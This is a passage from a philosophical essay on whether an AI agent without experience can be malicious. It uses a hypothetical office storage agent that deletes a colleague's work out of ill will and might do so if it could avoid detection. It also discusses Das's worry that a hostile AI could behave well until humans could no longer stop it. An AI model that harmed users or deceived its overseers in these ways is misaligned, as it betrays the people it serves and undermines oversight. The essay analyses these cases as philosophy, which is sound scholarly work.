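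Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrated part of this structure with three small robots. They told the robots that each would get either a placebo or a pill that made it unable to speak, and then secretly muted two of them. When a person asked which pill they had received, none of the robots could prove an answer, and each tried to say "I don't know." The third robot detected its own voice, added this to its stored facts, proved that it had not received the silencing pill, and said so.

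Bringsjord does not regard this robot as truly self-conscious, because he thinks self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness. He could likewise say that a machine satisfying his definition of evil has only the structure of an evil mind, so his work does not commit him to the claim that a machine without experience can be malicious. However, his detailed definition of an evil person includes no condition about experience. Someone who thinks malice needs experience would have to explain what the definition leaves out.

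### Labels, values and neural networks

In the proof about Ana, we could replace D with Q throughout and still reach the same conclusion. A critic could say that calling a formula a desire doesn't make it one. The group could reply that the inference rules give each operator its meaning. But none of the rules in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 paper involves desire. Until someone adds a principle like our third premise, hardly any inferences in the calculus depend on D.

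More rules would help only if the formulas also controlled what the agent does, as they do in the agents described in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021). If the storage agent worked this way, an engineer could remove premise 1 from its memory and see whether it left Ana's folder alone. If it left the folder alone, the formula would be playing the functional role of a desire and would no longer be just a label. Smithies would still deny that it was a desire, because he thinks desires involve pleasure.

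The test also matters for newer systems. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) provide a standard vocabulary for recording an agent's mental states, including which beliefs led to a desire and when the agent held that desire. They have tested it with language models. Such records could make an agent easier to understand, but they might not show what caused its actions. A program might record a wish for Ana to succeed while another part of it caused the deletion.

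Another problem is that the programmer decides what counts as harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord assume that someone has already assigned values to the effects, and note that learning these values could be very hard. In our proof, changing the value of Ana's loss from −1 to +1 would remove the harmful intent without changing the agent. Because we assign the value, the proof would also work for an agent that didn't know losing the work was bad for Ana, and Baehr would say that such an agent isn't malevolent.

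We can fix part of this by changing premise 1 to "the agent wants Ana to be worse off", so that the harm is part of what the agent desires. The agent then has to represent her interests, and we can use one of the formal accounts of harm to define "worse off". The programmer might still have supplied the agent's concept of harm, but this is a weaker objection, because children learn what harm is partly from adults and their spite is still their own.

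Neural networks present a more practical difficulty because they store what they have learned in millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can simply look up a formula such as D(s, now, lost holds later). Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that, to check a system against their doctrine, we need to know at least its intentions and what it is forbidden to do. They consider this check impossible for a complete black box. We could ask the system what it intends, but we would have to trust its answer. Sifakis agrees that current AI systems generally lack an explicit knowledge base that we can inspect.

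Bringsjord and Govindarajulu go further and deny that most machine learning produces knowledge. For them, an agent knows something only if it is true and the agent believes it and can justify the belief. On this view, a neural network that reliably predicted Ana's loss might still not know that she would lose her work, in which case premise 2 would be false. But malice may not require this kind of knowledge. A poisoner who correctly believes that a drink is deadly can be malicious even if he cannot justify the belief.

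The lack of a readable knowledge base makes it harder to tell whether a neural network is malicious, but it doesn't rule out malice. Nobody can read formulas in a human brain either, and we still say that people want and intend things. The logicist definition may not apply to neural networks or people if a belief has to be a stored sentence. If a belief is instead anything that plays the right role, the formulas can describe both, but we would need evidence from behaviour or from inside the system that the premises are true.

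## Whether beliefs and desires need consciousness

A premise such as "the agent wants Ana's work to be gone" can be true only if some state of the storage agent is about Ana's work. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which is different from intending to act. A driver's belief that the road bends is about the road. A sign with a bent arrow is also about the road, but only because people read it that way. The most general objection to malice without experience is that every state of an unconscious machine is like the sign. Engineers might read a stored number as "Ana loses her work", but without their reading, the number would not be about anything. The agent would then neither want Ana to be harmed nor believe that it was harming her.

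### Searle's connection principle

John Searle gave a well-known version of this objection in the early 1990s. His connection principle holds that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Every state that is about something has an aspectual shape, meaning that it represents its object in one way rather than another.
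2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.
3. Therefore every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Lois Lane can admire Superman and look down on Clark Kent because she thinks of the same man in two ways. Searle holds that only consciousness, and no fact about her neurons or behaviour, can determine which way she is thinking of him.

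His principle allows for malice that nobody feels at the time. A spiteful clerk is still spiteful in a dreamless sleep, and a grudge he has never admitted to himself is real if it could become conscious. But a machine that could never have an experience would have no grudges and would only behave as if it did.

The second step of Searle's argument is the weak one. Suppose Ana enters the contest under the pen name Heron, and the agent keeps separate records on Ana and Heron. If it wants Heron to lose, it will leave Ana's folder alone until it learns that Ana is Heron. If it wants Ana to lose, it will delete the folder at once. The agent represents one woman in two ways, and the difference lies in how it stores and uses information. Searle could answer that such behaviour is only evidence of an aspectual shape and doesn't amount to one. He would then have to say what the agent lacks, without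 just answering "consciousness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick argues that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness, and that the argument fails on a reading without that assumption.

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle never explains why consciousness, rather than some other property, should make the difference. They also doubt that an unconscious state always remains the same state when it becomes conscious. A word on the tip of your tongue influences your guesses, which tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables, but it has quite different effects once it comes to mind. If a state's effects partly determine which state it is, the conscious state may be a new one. Similarly, a grudge that the clerk finally admits might not be the state that had guided him for years.

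However, Fodor and Lepore concede it is plausible at first sight that a creature incapable of consciousness would have no beliefs or desires. They deny only that anyone has explained why. The storage agent may be such a creature, so the objection could still be right even if Searle's argument for it fails.

### Accounts of content that leave experience out

Three families of theory explain how a state can be about something without mentioning experience.

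Taking what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. On his view, a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way has beliefs in the only sense that anything does. For example, we can use the stance to predict that the agent in version D will search for Ana's real files after deleting a decoy. Kriegel notes in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* that Dennett regards all intentionality as derived. If he is right, human thoughts and road signs do not differ in the way the objection requires. His view seems to make malice depend on how observers choose to describe the agent, but Dennett can reply that the pattern in its behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it.

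Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan look instead at what a state is for. On Dretske's account, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can therefore be wrong, as a fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong when the tank is empty, because its function is to show how much fuel there is. Natural selection gives many states in animals their functions, and learning can too. Millikan emphasises the parts of the system that use the state. Suppose the agent's planner relies on a stored record, and training preserved the record because it helped the planner, which it did only when it matched who needed which files. On Millikan's theory, the record is then about who needs which files. A copy of the agent that formed by pure chance would have no such history, so on her theory it would at first believe nothing, even while it deleted the same folder. This odd result depends on the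 copy's lack of history, not on whether it feels anything.

Functionalists explain what makes a state a belief or a desire by its role in the whole system. Fodor and Lepore use roles to distinguish the two: someone who believes something tends to act on the assumption that it is true, while someone who desires it tends to act to make it true. Many functionalists think roles also determine what a belief or desire is about, but Fodor and Lepore don't.

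Semler observes that none of the most popular theories of belief seems to require consciousness. In her example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and takes her passport to Zurich without the belief crossing her mind. This shows that a belief can guide what someone does without being conscious at the time. Searle can accept that, because Kaitlyn's belief could become conscious if someone asked her about Switzerland.

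Woodward makes a deeper criticism, arguing that causal relations alone can't make a state be about anything. Theories that appeal only to roles inside the system fail to give states a definite content, and those that add causal links to the outside world sometimes give states the wrong content. For instance, they imply that an experience of red represents a way of reflecting light, which is not how red looks. This example is persuasive for colours, but it is less of a problem for causal theories when the state is supposed to be about lost files.

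### Experience as the source of content

Woodward's criticism belongs to a research programme that reverses the usual order of explanation. Its central notion is phenomenal intentionality, the aboutness that a state has purely because of what it is like to be in it. Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue that human mental life is full of it. Their argument runs:

1. Perceptual experience has content built into it. An experience of a picture hanging crooked is accurate only if there is a picture and it is crooked.
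2. A being with exactly your experiences throughout its life would therefore share this content, even if it were a brain in a vat.
3. It would also accept what its senses seemed to show, with the same feeling of accepting it, so it would share your perceptual beliefs.
4. With those beliefs and the same experiences of thinking, hoping and wondering, it would share many of your other attitudes, such as the thought that there is beer in the fridge.
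5. Therefore experience alone determines a great deal of what people's mental states are about.

The later steps assume that thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and inner speech. Horgan and Tienson give the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which sounds the same whether it is about making visits or receiving them, but feels different on the two readings. In a similar experiment on himself, Robert Wilson noticed images of a televised speech when he had the thought that George Bush was president, but nothing of the kind when he had the same thought again after a short break. Such disagreements are hard to settle because each side relies on introspection. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that there isn't enough reason to think that experience determines even perceptual belief.

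Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that experience is enough for content. The objection to malicious machines needs the claim that nothing else is enough. A brain in a vat might have beliefs because of its experiences, and the storage agent might still have beliefs because of its training and its links to the office. Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality make the stronger claim that all content either consists in experience or derives from it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates this as a claim about the states that actually exist and allows that other kinds of content are possible, so it would take a further argument to show that the storage agent has no beliefs.

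Kriegel finds a common pattern in the arguments that philosophers have offered:

1. Only phenomenal intentionality has a certain feature, F.
2. Only intentionality with F is basic, meaning that it doesn't borrow its content from something else.
3. Therefore only phenomenal intentionality is basic.

The most common choice for F is determinate content. People think about rabbits, not about undetached rabbit parts, but whatever tracks rabbits also tracks their undetached parts. Evolution can't favour tracking one over the other, because both are equally useful. Proponents argue that if no physical fact distinguishes the two thoughts, the difference must lie in what it is like to have them.

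Even if this argument is right, an engineer can still settle the questions about the storage agent's desires that matter to Ana. For example, the agent will stop at the decoy if it wants an empty folder, but not if it wants her to lose her work. No test will show whether it wants Ana to suffer or wants a collection of undetached Ana parts to suffer, but it is hard to see why its ill will should depend on the answer. The first premise is therefore less damaging for malice than for a general theory of content. Dennett would also reject the second premise, because he doesn't think that human thoughts are perfectly determinate either. Defenders of the argument must also reject physicalism, which is false if human thoughts are fully determinate and all the physical facts together leave them undetermined.

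Other philosophers choose subjectivity as F. Tree rings represent a tree's age to a botanist, but a conscious thought represents something to the person who has it, without anyone else reading it. Kriegel considers whether Millikan could explain this, since on her account a state represents something to the systems that use it. He doubts it, first because those systems can be mere parts of a mind, as when one stage of visual processing feeds another. His second reason is that being available for use is a standing condition, while being present to a thinker happens at a particular time.

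Neither reason clearly rules out malice. If the record of Ana's loss guides the agent's planning as a whole and the agent can report it, more than one isolated part of the agent is using it. Ill will is also mostly a standing condition, since the clerk still bears his grudge while he is thinking about something else.

Standing conditions are awkward for the whole programme because nobody claims that they are felt. Galen Strawson accepts the consequence and says that having a belief is not being in any state with content. Searle treats a standing belief as a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Christopher Peacocke objects with the case of someone who sincerely thinks non-sexist thoughts but behaves in plainly sexist ways, and whom we would naturally describe as having unconscious sexist beliefs. The same seems true of malice. A woman might think warmly of her sister but spend twenty years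 finding ways to spoil her sister's jobs and friendships, changing her methods whenever her sister recovers. Most people would judge her attitude by this behaviour rather than by her warm thoughts. She is conscious, so the case doesn't show that an unconscious being could be malicious. It does suggest that when function conflicts with conscious thought, function can determine which attitude a person has.

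### The zombie poisoner

A man puts arsenic in his sister's tea because he wants her to suffer, and he has nothing else to gain. He reads about doses, lies to her doctor and raises the dose when she gets better. When she switches to coffee, he poisons the coffee. Now imagine that he has a zombie twin of the kind David Chalmers made famous, physically identical to him but without subjective experience. Is the twin malicious?

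A functionalist must say that the twin, though it lacks consciousness, wants its sister to suffer and believes that arsenic will make her suffer. It follows that someone can be the target of real ill will that nobody has ever felt. The functionalist must also count the twin's confession "I want her to suffer" as true but "I feel a thrill when she coughs" as false, unless a thrill is a functional state too.

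Searle must deny that the twin has beliefs or desires, and so must anyone who thinks that all content depends on the thinker's own experience. On their view, the twin doesn't even believe that there is arsenic in the tea. They can still explain why the dose goes up by describing the machinery in its head, and say that it behaves as if it wanted its sister to suffer. She would be wise to treat this "as if" desire just like a real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of phenomenal intentionality grant this, pointing out that everyone agrees on what unconscious states do and that it is useful to treat them as representations. The dispute is over whether they really are representations.

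Smithies would also deny that the twin is malicious, but his reason would be his pleasure-based account of desire. He could therefore deny this without deciding whether the twin has beliefs.

The zombie is hard to use as evidence because we can't describe its motives neutrally. Saying that it poisons the tea because it wants her to suffer assumes that wanting is functional, while saying that it only moves as though it wanted this assumes the opposite. Both sides accept the facts about the arsenic, the doctor and the coffee, but those facts don't settle whether the zombie wants her to suffer. Wilson similarly argued that people's intuitions about brains in vats come from their theories. Someone who thinks that any complete duplicate of a human would be conscious has a further reason to set the case aside, because on that view the supposed zombie would have feelings.

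### Looking for malice in how a system feels

Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes detecting malice through indicators of how an AI system feels as well as how it behaves. Das worries that a hostile system might deceive humans by behaving well until they could no longer stop it, and that the usual signs of agency, such as flexible pursuit of goals, are the same in hostile and altruistic systems.

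The proposed indicators come from integrated information theory, which starts from the nature of experience and works out what a physical system must be like to have it. According to the theory, a conscious system has causal power over itself, in that its past states shape its present and future ones. This causal structure must also be unified, so that dividing it would destroy some of that power. A number called Φ (phi) measures how much would be lost. The theory identifies an experience with the structure that has the highest Φ among those that overlap, and how the experience feels with that structure's shape. Das infers that malicious and altruistic purposes would have different shapes, arguing that pretending to be kind feels different from being kind and that "a conscious system cannot fake its phenomenology".

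Das acknowledges that the calculations are feasible only for simple systems and that nobody has catalogued which shapes correspond to which feelings. An early attempt to connect the two concerns the feeling that space is extended, which is very different from spite.

Building the library also raises a problem of principle, because researchers would need examples of systems already known to be malicious. They could ask human volunteers about their feelings, but they couldn't simply trust an AI system's answers, because the method was devised to deal with deception. They would first have to identify malice by the system's aims, which is a functional test. Das also distinguishes real from feigned altruism by whether its purpose is selfless or self-interested. These purposes lead to different choices in some circumstances, so an investigator could in principle look for them without measuring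 feelings.

Das's account of purpose is too broad as well. It treats the flow from past states to future ones as purposive in itself, although one state can lead to another without any purpose. A high Φ also does not indicate hostility, since a very kind being could be highly conscious too.

Das assumes that future AI systems will be conscious and asks how to monitor them. This assumption doesn't show that an unconscious system couldn't be malicious. If the storage agent had no experience, Das's monitoring method would find no hostile feeling in it, whatever the agent was planning to do to Ana.

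### Whether language models believe anything

These theories also affect how much we can learn from what a language model writes. *AI Wellbeing* concluded that language agents can have beliefs under many theories of belief. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, urge caution about the evidence because people readily see minds in very simple things. Viewers of an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's similar tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds.

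The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that language models differ from earlier chatbots. The impression of talking to an agent quickly faded with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, but it survives long exchanges with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that better performance might only make the illusion stronger. They think each capacity needs its own evidence, but they don't conclude that every claim about a machine's mind is mistaken.

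The theories of content differ on what that evidence would be. For Dennett, a model's consistency matters directly, because a system that contradicts itself is harder to predict from any set of beliefs. Dretske and Millikan would look at what training selected for. A state that training preserved only because it helped predict the next word might be about words, while one that developed because it helped an agent keep track of files could be about files. A functionalist would ask whether the model uses the same information when it talks, plans and acts.

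Semler mentions a further test that a machine without feelings could pass. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Likewise, an agent that can represent Ana losing her work and Ben winning a contest should be able to represent Ben losing his work. Semler doesn't claim that existing systems meet the standards for having concepts. But on a functional view, failing this test would count against a model's having beliefs, whether or not the model was conscious. For Searle, passing it would not show that the model had beliefs.

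### Which theories permit malice without experience

The following table assumes that wanting something does not itself require pleasure. Anyone who thinks it does will answer "no" in every row.

| Theory | What makes a state about Ana's loss | Can an agent without experience be malicious? |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Treating the agent as having the state reliably predicts what it does | Yes |
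| Information and function (Dretske, Millikan) | The state has the function of tracking or bringing about her loss | Yes, if selection, learning or design gave it that function |
| Functionalism | The state's role in the agent, often together with its links to the world | Yes |
| Connection principle (Searle) | The state is conscious or could become so | No, if the agent could never be conscious |
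| All content is felt (Strawson) | The experience itself | No |
| Content from links to one's own experiences (Horgan and Tienson) | The state is felt, or connects in the right way to states that are | No |
| Content from interpretation (Kriegel) | The state is felt, or an ideal conscious interpreter would ascribe that content to it | Yes, but only with derived content |

Kriegel's theory is a surprising exception among those that start from experience. He holds that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideally rational and well-informed interpreter would ascribe to it, and that this interpreter's own thoughts are conscious. Such an interpreter might well conclude that the agent in version D wants Ana to lose her work. The agent would then have that desire, though its content would depend on a possible conscious mind outside it. Unlike an angry letter, the agent would adapt to reach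 its target, for example by looking up Ana's new address if she moved. This difference answers the objection that ill will which depends on an outside mind is no more real than the anger in a letter.

The "no" answers also leave open what consciousness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that experience could be the source of all content and still be a functional state. In that case, a machine with the right organisation would have experience, and malice would never occur without experience. A functional definition could still identify every case of malice, because it would include the functions that make a being conscious.

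## Whether a malicious agent must be open to blame

Someone may accept that an unconscious storage agent could want Ana to lose her work and still refuse to call it malicious, because calling someone malicious usually means accusing them. Accusing a file manager can seem as pointless as suing a filing cabinet. The reasoning behind this refusal is:

1. A malicious agent is to blame for its malice.
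2. Only a moral agent can be to blame for anything.
3. Only a conscious being can be a moral agent.
4. Therefore a being without consciousness cannot be malicious.

Philosophers who write about machines mostly argue about the third claim. The conclusion depends just as much on the claim that a malicious agent is always open to blame, and that claim is easier to doubt.

### Malice without blame

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), imagines someone injecting a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The man therefore does not freely choose what he does. Suppose the drug also makes him want his neighbour to suffer, and he spends the evening planning how to make that happen. He is malicious that evening, but we would blame the person who injected him.

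A critic could say that the ill will comes from the drug and isn't really his, but this objection is less convincing when the ill will is permanent. A man whose family taught him from infancy to hate the people across the river may deserve less blame than someone who came to hate them as an adult, but the hatred is still his. The agent in version D ranks outcomes in which Ana loses above the others, and it could be like this man if it has done so since it began operating.

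Some philosophers excuse machines from blame because of how they were made. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that an agent controlled by a table it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that designed systems generally cannot be responsible because they are not autonomous. If these arguments are right, Ana should blame the developers, but the agent may still have wanted her to lose her work.

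Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, comes closer to defending the link between malice and blame. Drawing on the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Nailer describes a basic kind of moral agency, the ability to act out of good or ill will. It requires desires about other people's mental states, but not control over one's actions, endorsement of them or any particular history. Nailer tentatively concludes that children acquire it at around 18 months and that a few animal species may have it too. On this view, a two-year-old who wants his sister to cry is open to blame, but this blame is only a negative attitude towards him and doesn't imply that anyone should punish him.

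"Blame" therefore has a weak sense and a strong one, and the argument against malicious machines works only if all its premises are true in the same sense. In the weak sense, blaming an agent means judging that its will is bad. A malicious agent is then obviously open to blame, but it is unclear why only a conscious being could have a bad will. In the strong sense, blaming someone means resenting them or holding them liable to punishment. It is more plausible that this kind of blame requires consciousness, but the toddler and the drugged man show that someone can be malicious without deserving resentment or punishment.

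Semler's thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), makes a related distinction between agents that can act wrongly and agents that others can hold responsible. She thinks AI systems could in principle be both, but that existing ones are neither, because they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. If she is right that they cannot act intentionally, they cannot be malicious either, whatever blame requires. *AI Wellbeing* concludes, by contrast, that language agents do have beliefs and desires. This disagreement bears directly on whether they can be malicious, while the dispute over responsibility matters only if a malicious agent must be open to blame.

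### Why responsibility might require feeling

According to Himma, a moral agent needs two capacities. It must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves several abilities:

- understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it
- recognising which facts make a principle relevant
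- applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

Himma acknowledges that none of these explicitly mentions consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. He also argues that praise and punishment are rational only towards beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This argument is about how to respond to an agent, so it supports a limit on strong blame but doesn't establish whether the agent wanted to hurt anyone.

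Véliz argues that a moral agent must govern itself and respond to reasons, and that algorithms do neither. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who click on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot ask whether it is right to prey on them, or quit and find more ethical work. Likewise, a killer robot cannot think about the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist.

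These examples involve programs with fixed tasks. A language model that refuses to translate instructions for making an explosive at least behaves as if it were responding to a moral reason. Véliz would not accept the refusal as evidence that it is, because she doubts that even a perfect imitation is enough. She thinks that if someone asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, it is unclear whether the zombie, which has never felt pain, moves for that reason. This is again the dispute over whether understanding pain requires having felt it.

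Véliz also connects responsibility to malice. She quotes Arpaly's definition of ill will as "responsiveness to sinister reasons", meaning reasons that by their nature conflict with morality, and concludes that zombies and algorithms cannot act from ill will because they are not sentient. But the definition covers only the reasons an agent acts on, not what the agent feels, so she also needs the premise that only sentient beings can respond to reasons. She bases this premise on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act morally, and that passions must do so. Even if Hume is right, she still has to show that a desire cannot motivate an agent without being felt.

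### Responsibility without feeling

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. They require only that it respond to its surroundings, change its own state without outside prompting, and be able to change the rules governing those changes. Such an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and morally evil if any of them violates it.

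Suppose the office's threshold is that no action may destroy the only copy of someone's work. The storage agent would then be evil both in version D, where it wants Ana to lose her work, and in version B, where it only wants disk space. This threshold may be useful for deciding which programs to switch off, but it doesn't define malice because it ignores what the agent is trying to do.

Véliz reports that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. She objects that morality is about evaluation, so identifying someone as a moral agent already means evaluating them as responsible. But we sometimes evaluate conduct without holding the agent responsible. For example, parents tell a toddler that biting is wrong before they think he can be held responsible for it.

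Semler keeps the usual, stricter requirements for moral agency and argues that an agent without experience can meet them. These requirements include intentional action, moral concepts, moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. She divides the last into three parts and illustrates the first two with Aleks, who can walk home by a quick route and injure a bystander, or take a slower route and injure nobody. He is sensitive to moral considerations if he notices that the injury matters. He recognises a moral reason if he treats the injury as counting against the quick route. The third part is control, which means that an agent would decide differently if the reasons were different.

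An agent with ill will could use similar abilities for the opposite purpose. A malicious Aleks would notice the bystander and treat the injury as a reason to take the quick route. If the bystander moved to the slow route, Aleks would take that one instead. None of this obviously requires him to feel anything. This behaviour gives Arpaly's phrase about sinister reasons a functional meaning, and an engineer could look for the same pattern in the storage agent.

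Véliz also objects that feelings motivate us, since we remember what pain is like and flinch when we consider hurting someone. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the view that people always act for their own benefit. If people sometimes do the right thing regardless of how it will make them feel, moral motivation doesn't always depend on feelings. This reply is incomplete, because people who act without seeking pleasure have still felt pleasure and pain all their lives. Semler answers more directly that an unfeeling agent could have desires that move it to act. She adds that such an agent might have more desires about others than about itself, since it gains no felt benefit from satisfying its own. By the same reasoning, if it wanted someone to suffer, its desire might be less selfish than a human sadist's.

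Gudmunsen argues that our concept of moral agency doesn't require consciousness, since we are good at judging who is a moral agent but don't know which other beings are conscious. Gudmunsen considers the objections that we do know other humans are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are hard or impossible to check. People could recognise gold, for example, long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Gudmunsen replies by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is much harder to establish. This answers the first objection better than the second, because a hidden condition could apply to non-humans too.

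Hatcher, in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, defends the narrower requirement that people can be blameworthy only for what they do in response to a reason they are conscious of. The paper opens with Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house in 1987 and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him. The acquittal seems right, but whatever Parks was experiencing, he seems to have lacked access consciousness, because he could not use what he knew about her, or about right and wrong, in deciding what to do. He had also been on good terms with her, so he is not an example of blameless malice. Shepherd (2020) observes that philosophers have not settled what about consciousness seems to matter for moral responsibility.

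Semler concedes that her argument does not refute theories that give emotions a central role in responsibility, such as those of P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker. For Strawson, to hold someone responsible is to be ready to resent them or be indignant at what they do. Semler expects that people who accept such theories will be unconvinced, and may even treat her argument as support for them. She places the burden of proof on anyone else who thinks consciousness is necessary to say which capacity her imagined agent lacks and why responsibility requires it.

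### Psychopaths

Psychopaths may knowingly intend harm but feel little or no guilt or compassion. Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, uses psychopaths to ask how we should treat AI agents, which also lack moral emotions but can pursue goals effectively. She acknowledges that the two lack these emotions for different reasons, because psychopaths are conscious and can in principle have them.

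Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do. Those who think they are not argue that psychopaths do not really understand why harming people is wrong. In a study that Nerantzi describes, researchers asked psychopaths why it was wrong to hit a child to make her cry, and some replied that it was "not socially acceptable". They seemed to treat violence as a breach of etiquette, like talking in class. If responsibility requires responding to moral reasons as moral reasons, these people are not fully responsible. Véliz agrees that psychopaths are not full moral agents. She also notes that those who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, which suggests to her that reduced sentience may contribute to their indifference.

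Those who hold psychopaths responsible often draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that blaming people involves demanding that they justify what they did. A psychopath can understand this demand and explain his reasons. If he thinks another person's injury doesn't count against an action, he is making a judgment about that person, and others can blame him for it. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. Current law is similar, since the insanity defence covers people who are deluded about what they are doing but not people who merely lack compassion.

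Suppose a psychopath spends months driving a colleague to despair and gets nothing else out of it. People who disagree about whether to hold him responsible can still agree that he wants the colleague to suffer and knows what he is doing. They can call him malicious without settling their disagreement. Malice therefore doesn't seem to require guilt or compassion.

Most of the harm Nerantzi has in mind is not malicious in this sense. She compares AI agents with "subclinical" psychopaths, who plan carefully and often succeed in business. They are self-interested, so they are more like the agent in version C, which deletes Ana's work to make her withdraw from a contest. An agent without compassion lacks one reason not to harm people, but it need not want to harm them. An amoral agent of this type would leave Ana alone if hurting her brought no advantage.

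Lagioia and Sartor, whose work Nerantzi discusses, argue that if the law holds subclinical psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can pursue goals rationally, certain AI systems might meet the same standard. But if a lack of moral emotions excuses AI systems, consistency may require us to excuse psychopaths too. Nerantzi does not choose between these conclusions. Someone who instead excuses AI systems because they lack all experience does not have to excuse psychopaths, who do have experiences.

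### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Véliz says that punishing a robot would be "mere staging", because it feels nothing and values nothing. Locking it in a cell, for example, would punish it only if it valued freedom. But an agent might value things without feeling anything. If the storage agent has desires in the functional sense, we can frustrate them even if it doesn't suffer.

Whether this counts as punishment depends on what punishment is for. On a retributive view, wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, so punishing an agent that cannot suffer makes no sense. Deterrence requires only that the agent take consequences into account. Nerantzi suggests looking at economic motives for avoiding sanctions instead of motives based on suffering. Suppose that in version D, Ana's loss is worth 5 to the agent, but if it deletes her folder, the office will cut its storage quota,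 a loss worth −8 to it. Deleting the folder would then be worth −3 and leaving it alone 0, so the agent would leave it alone. It would still want Ana to lose her work, though, and might delete the folder if it found a way to avoid detection.

Whether an agent can suffer also affects whether blaming it is fair. Nerantzi explains that, for philosophers who follow Strawson, blame is a burden because it exposes a person to resentment and condemnation. It would be unfair to impose this burden on a child or, in their view, on someone incapable of moral understanding. But resentment cannot hurt an agent that feels nothing, so this argument from fairness gives Ana no reason to spare it. She might still decide that resentment is pointless, because the agent will never feel remorse.

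Blame can have other purposes even if its target can't suffer. Ana could demand that the agent explain the deletion and restore what it can. Her colleagues could stop trusting it with their files, and the office could make clear that the deletion was an attack on her, not an accident. All these responses depend on knowing that the agent aimed at her loss. They wouldn't require the agent to feel ashamed, though someone who believes blame must be meant to elicit remorse could say they only resemble blame.

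Véliz objects that blaming machines might let the people who design and deploy them escape responsibility, and might encourage recklessness. This is a good practical reason not to put a program on trial, but it doesn't show that the program lacks ill will, because one agent's malice doesn't excuse another's recklessness. A nightclub owner who hires a bouncer known to enjoy beating people up is to blame for the beatings, but the bouncer is still malicious.

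### How people judge robots and companies

Arguments about what "malice" or "blame" means often rely on what people would naturally say, and psychologists can test some of these claims. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the answers of 513. Everyone read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. The story varied in three ways:

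- Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions".
- Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not.
- In a dry season, many people became seriously ill; in a rainy season, nobody did.

This made twelve versions. Each participant read one, then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, and whether Jarvis wanted to pollute it.

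| Rating | When Jarvis knew about the pollution | Human, company and robot compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | Much higher | No overall difference |
| Blame | Much higher | Robot somewhat lower |
| Knowledge | Much higher | No overall difference |
| Desire to pollute | Higher, but still below the midpoint | No overall difference |

Knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors didn't explain, compared with about 4% for whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer also checked whether people were speaking loosely when they said that the robot "knew". They offered four descriptions on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. People did not prefer a more cautious description for the robot than for the human, as they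 would have been expected to if they had meant only that the robot stored some data.

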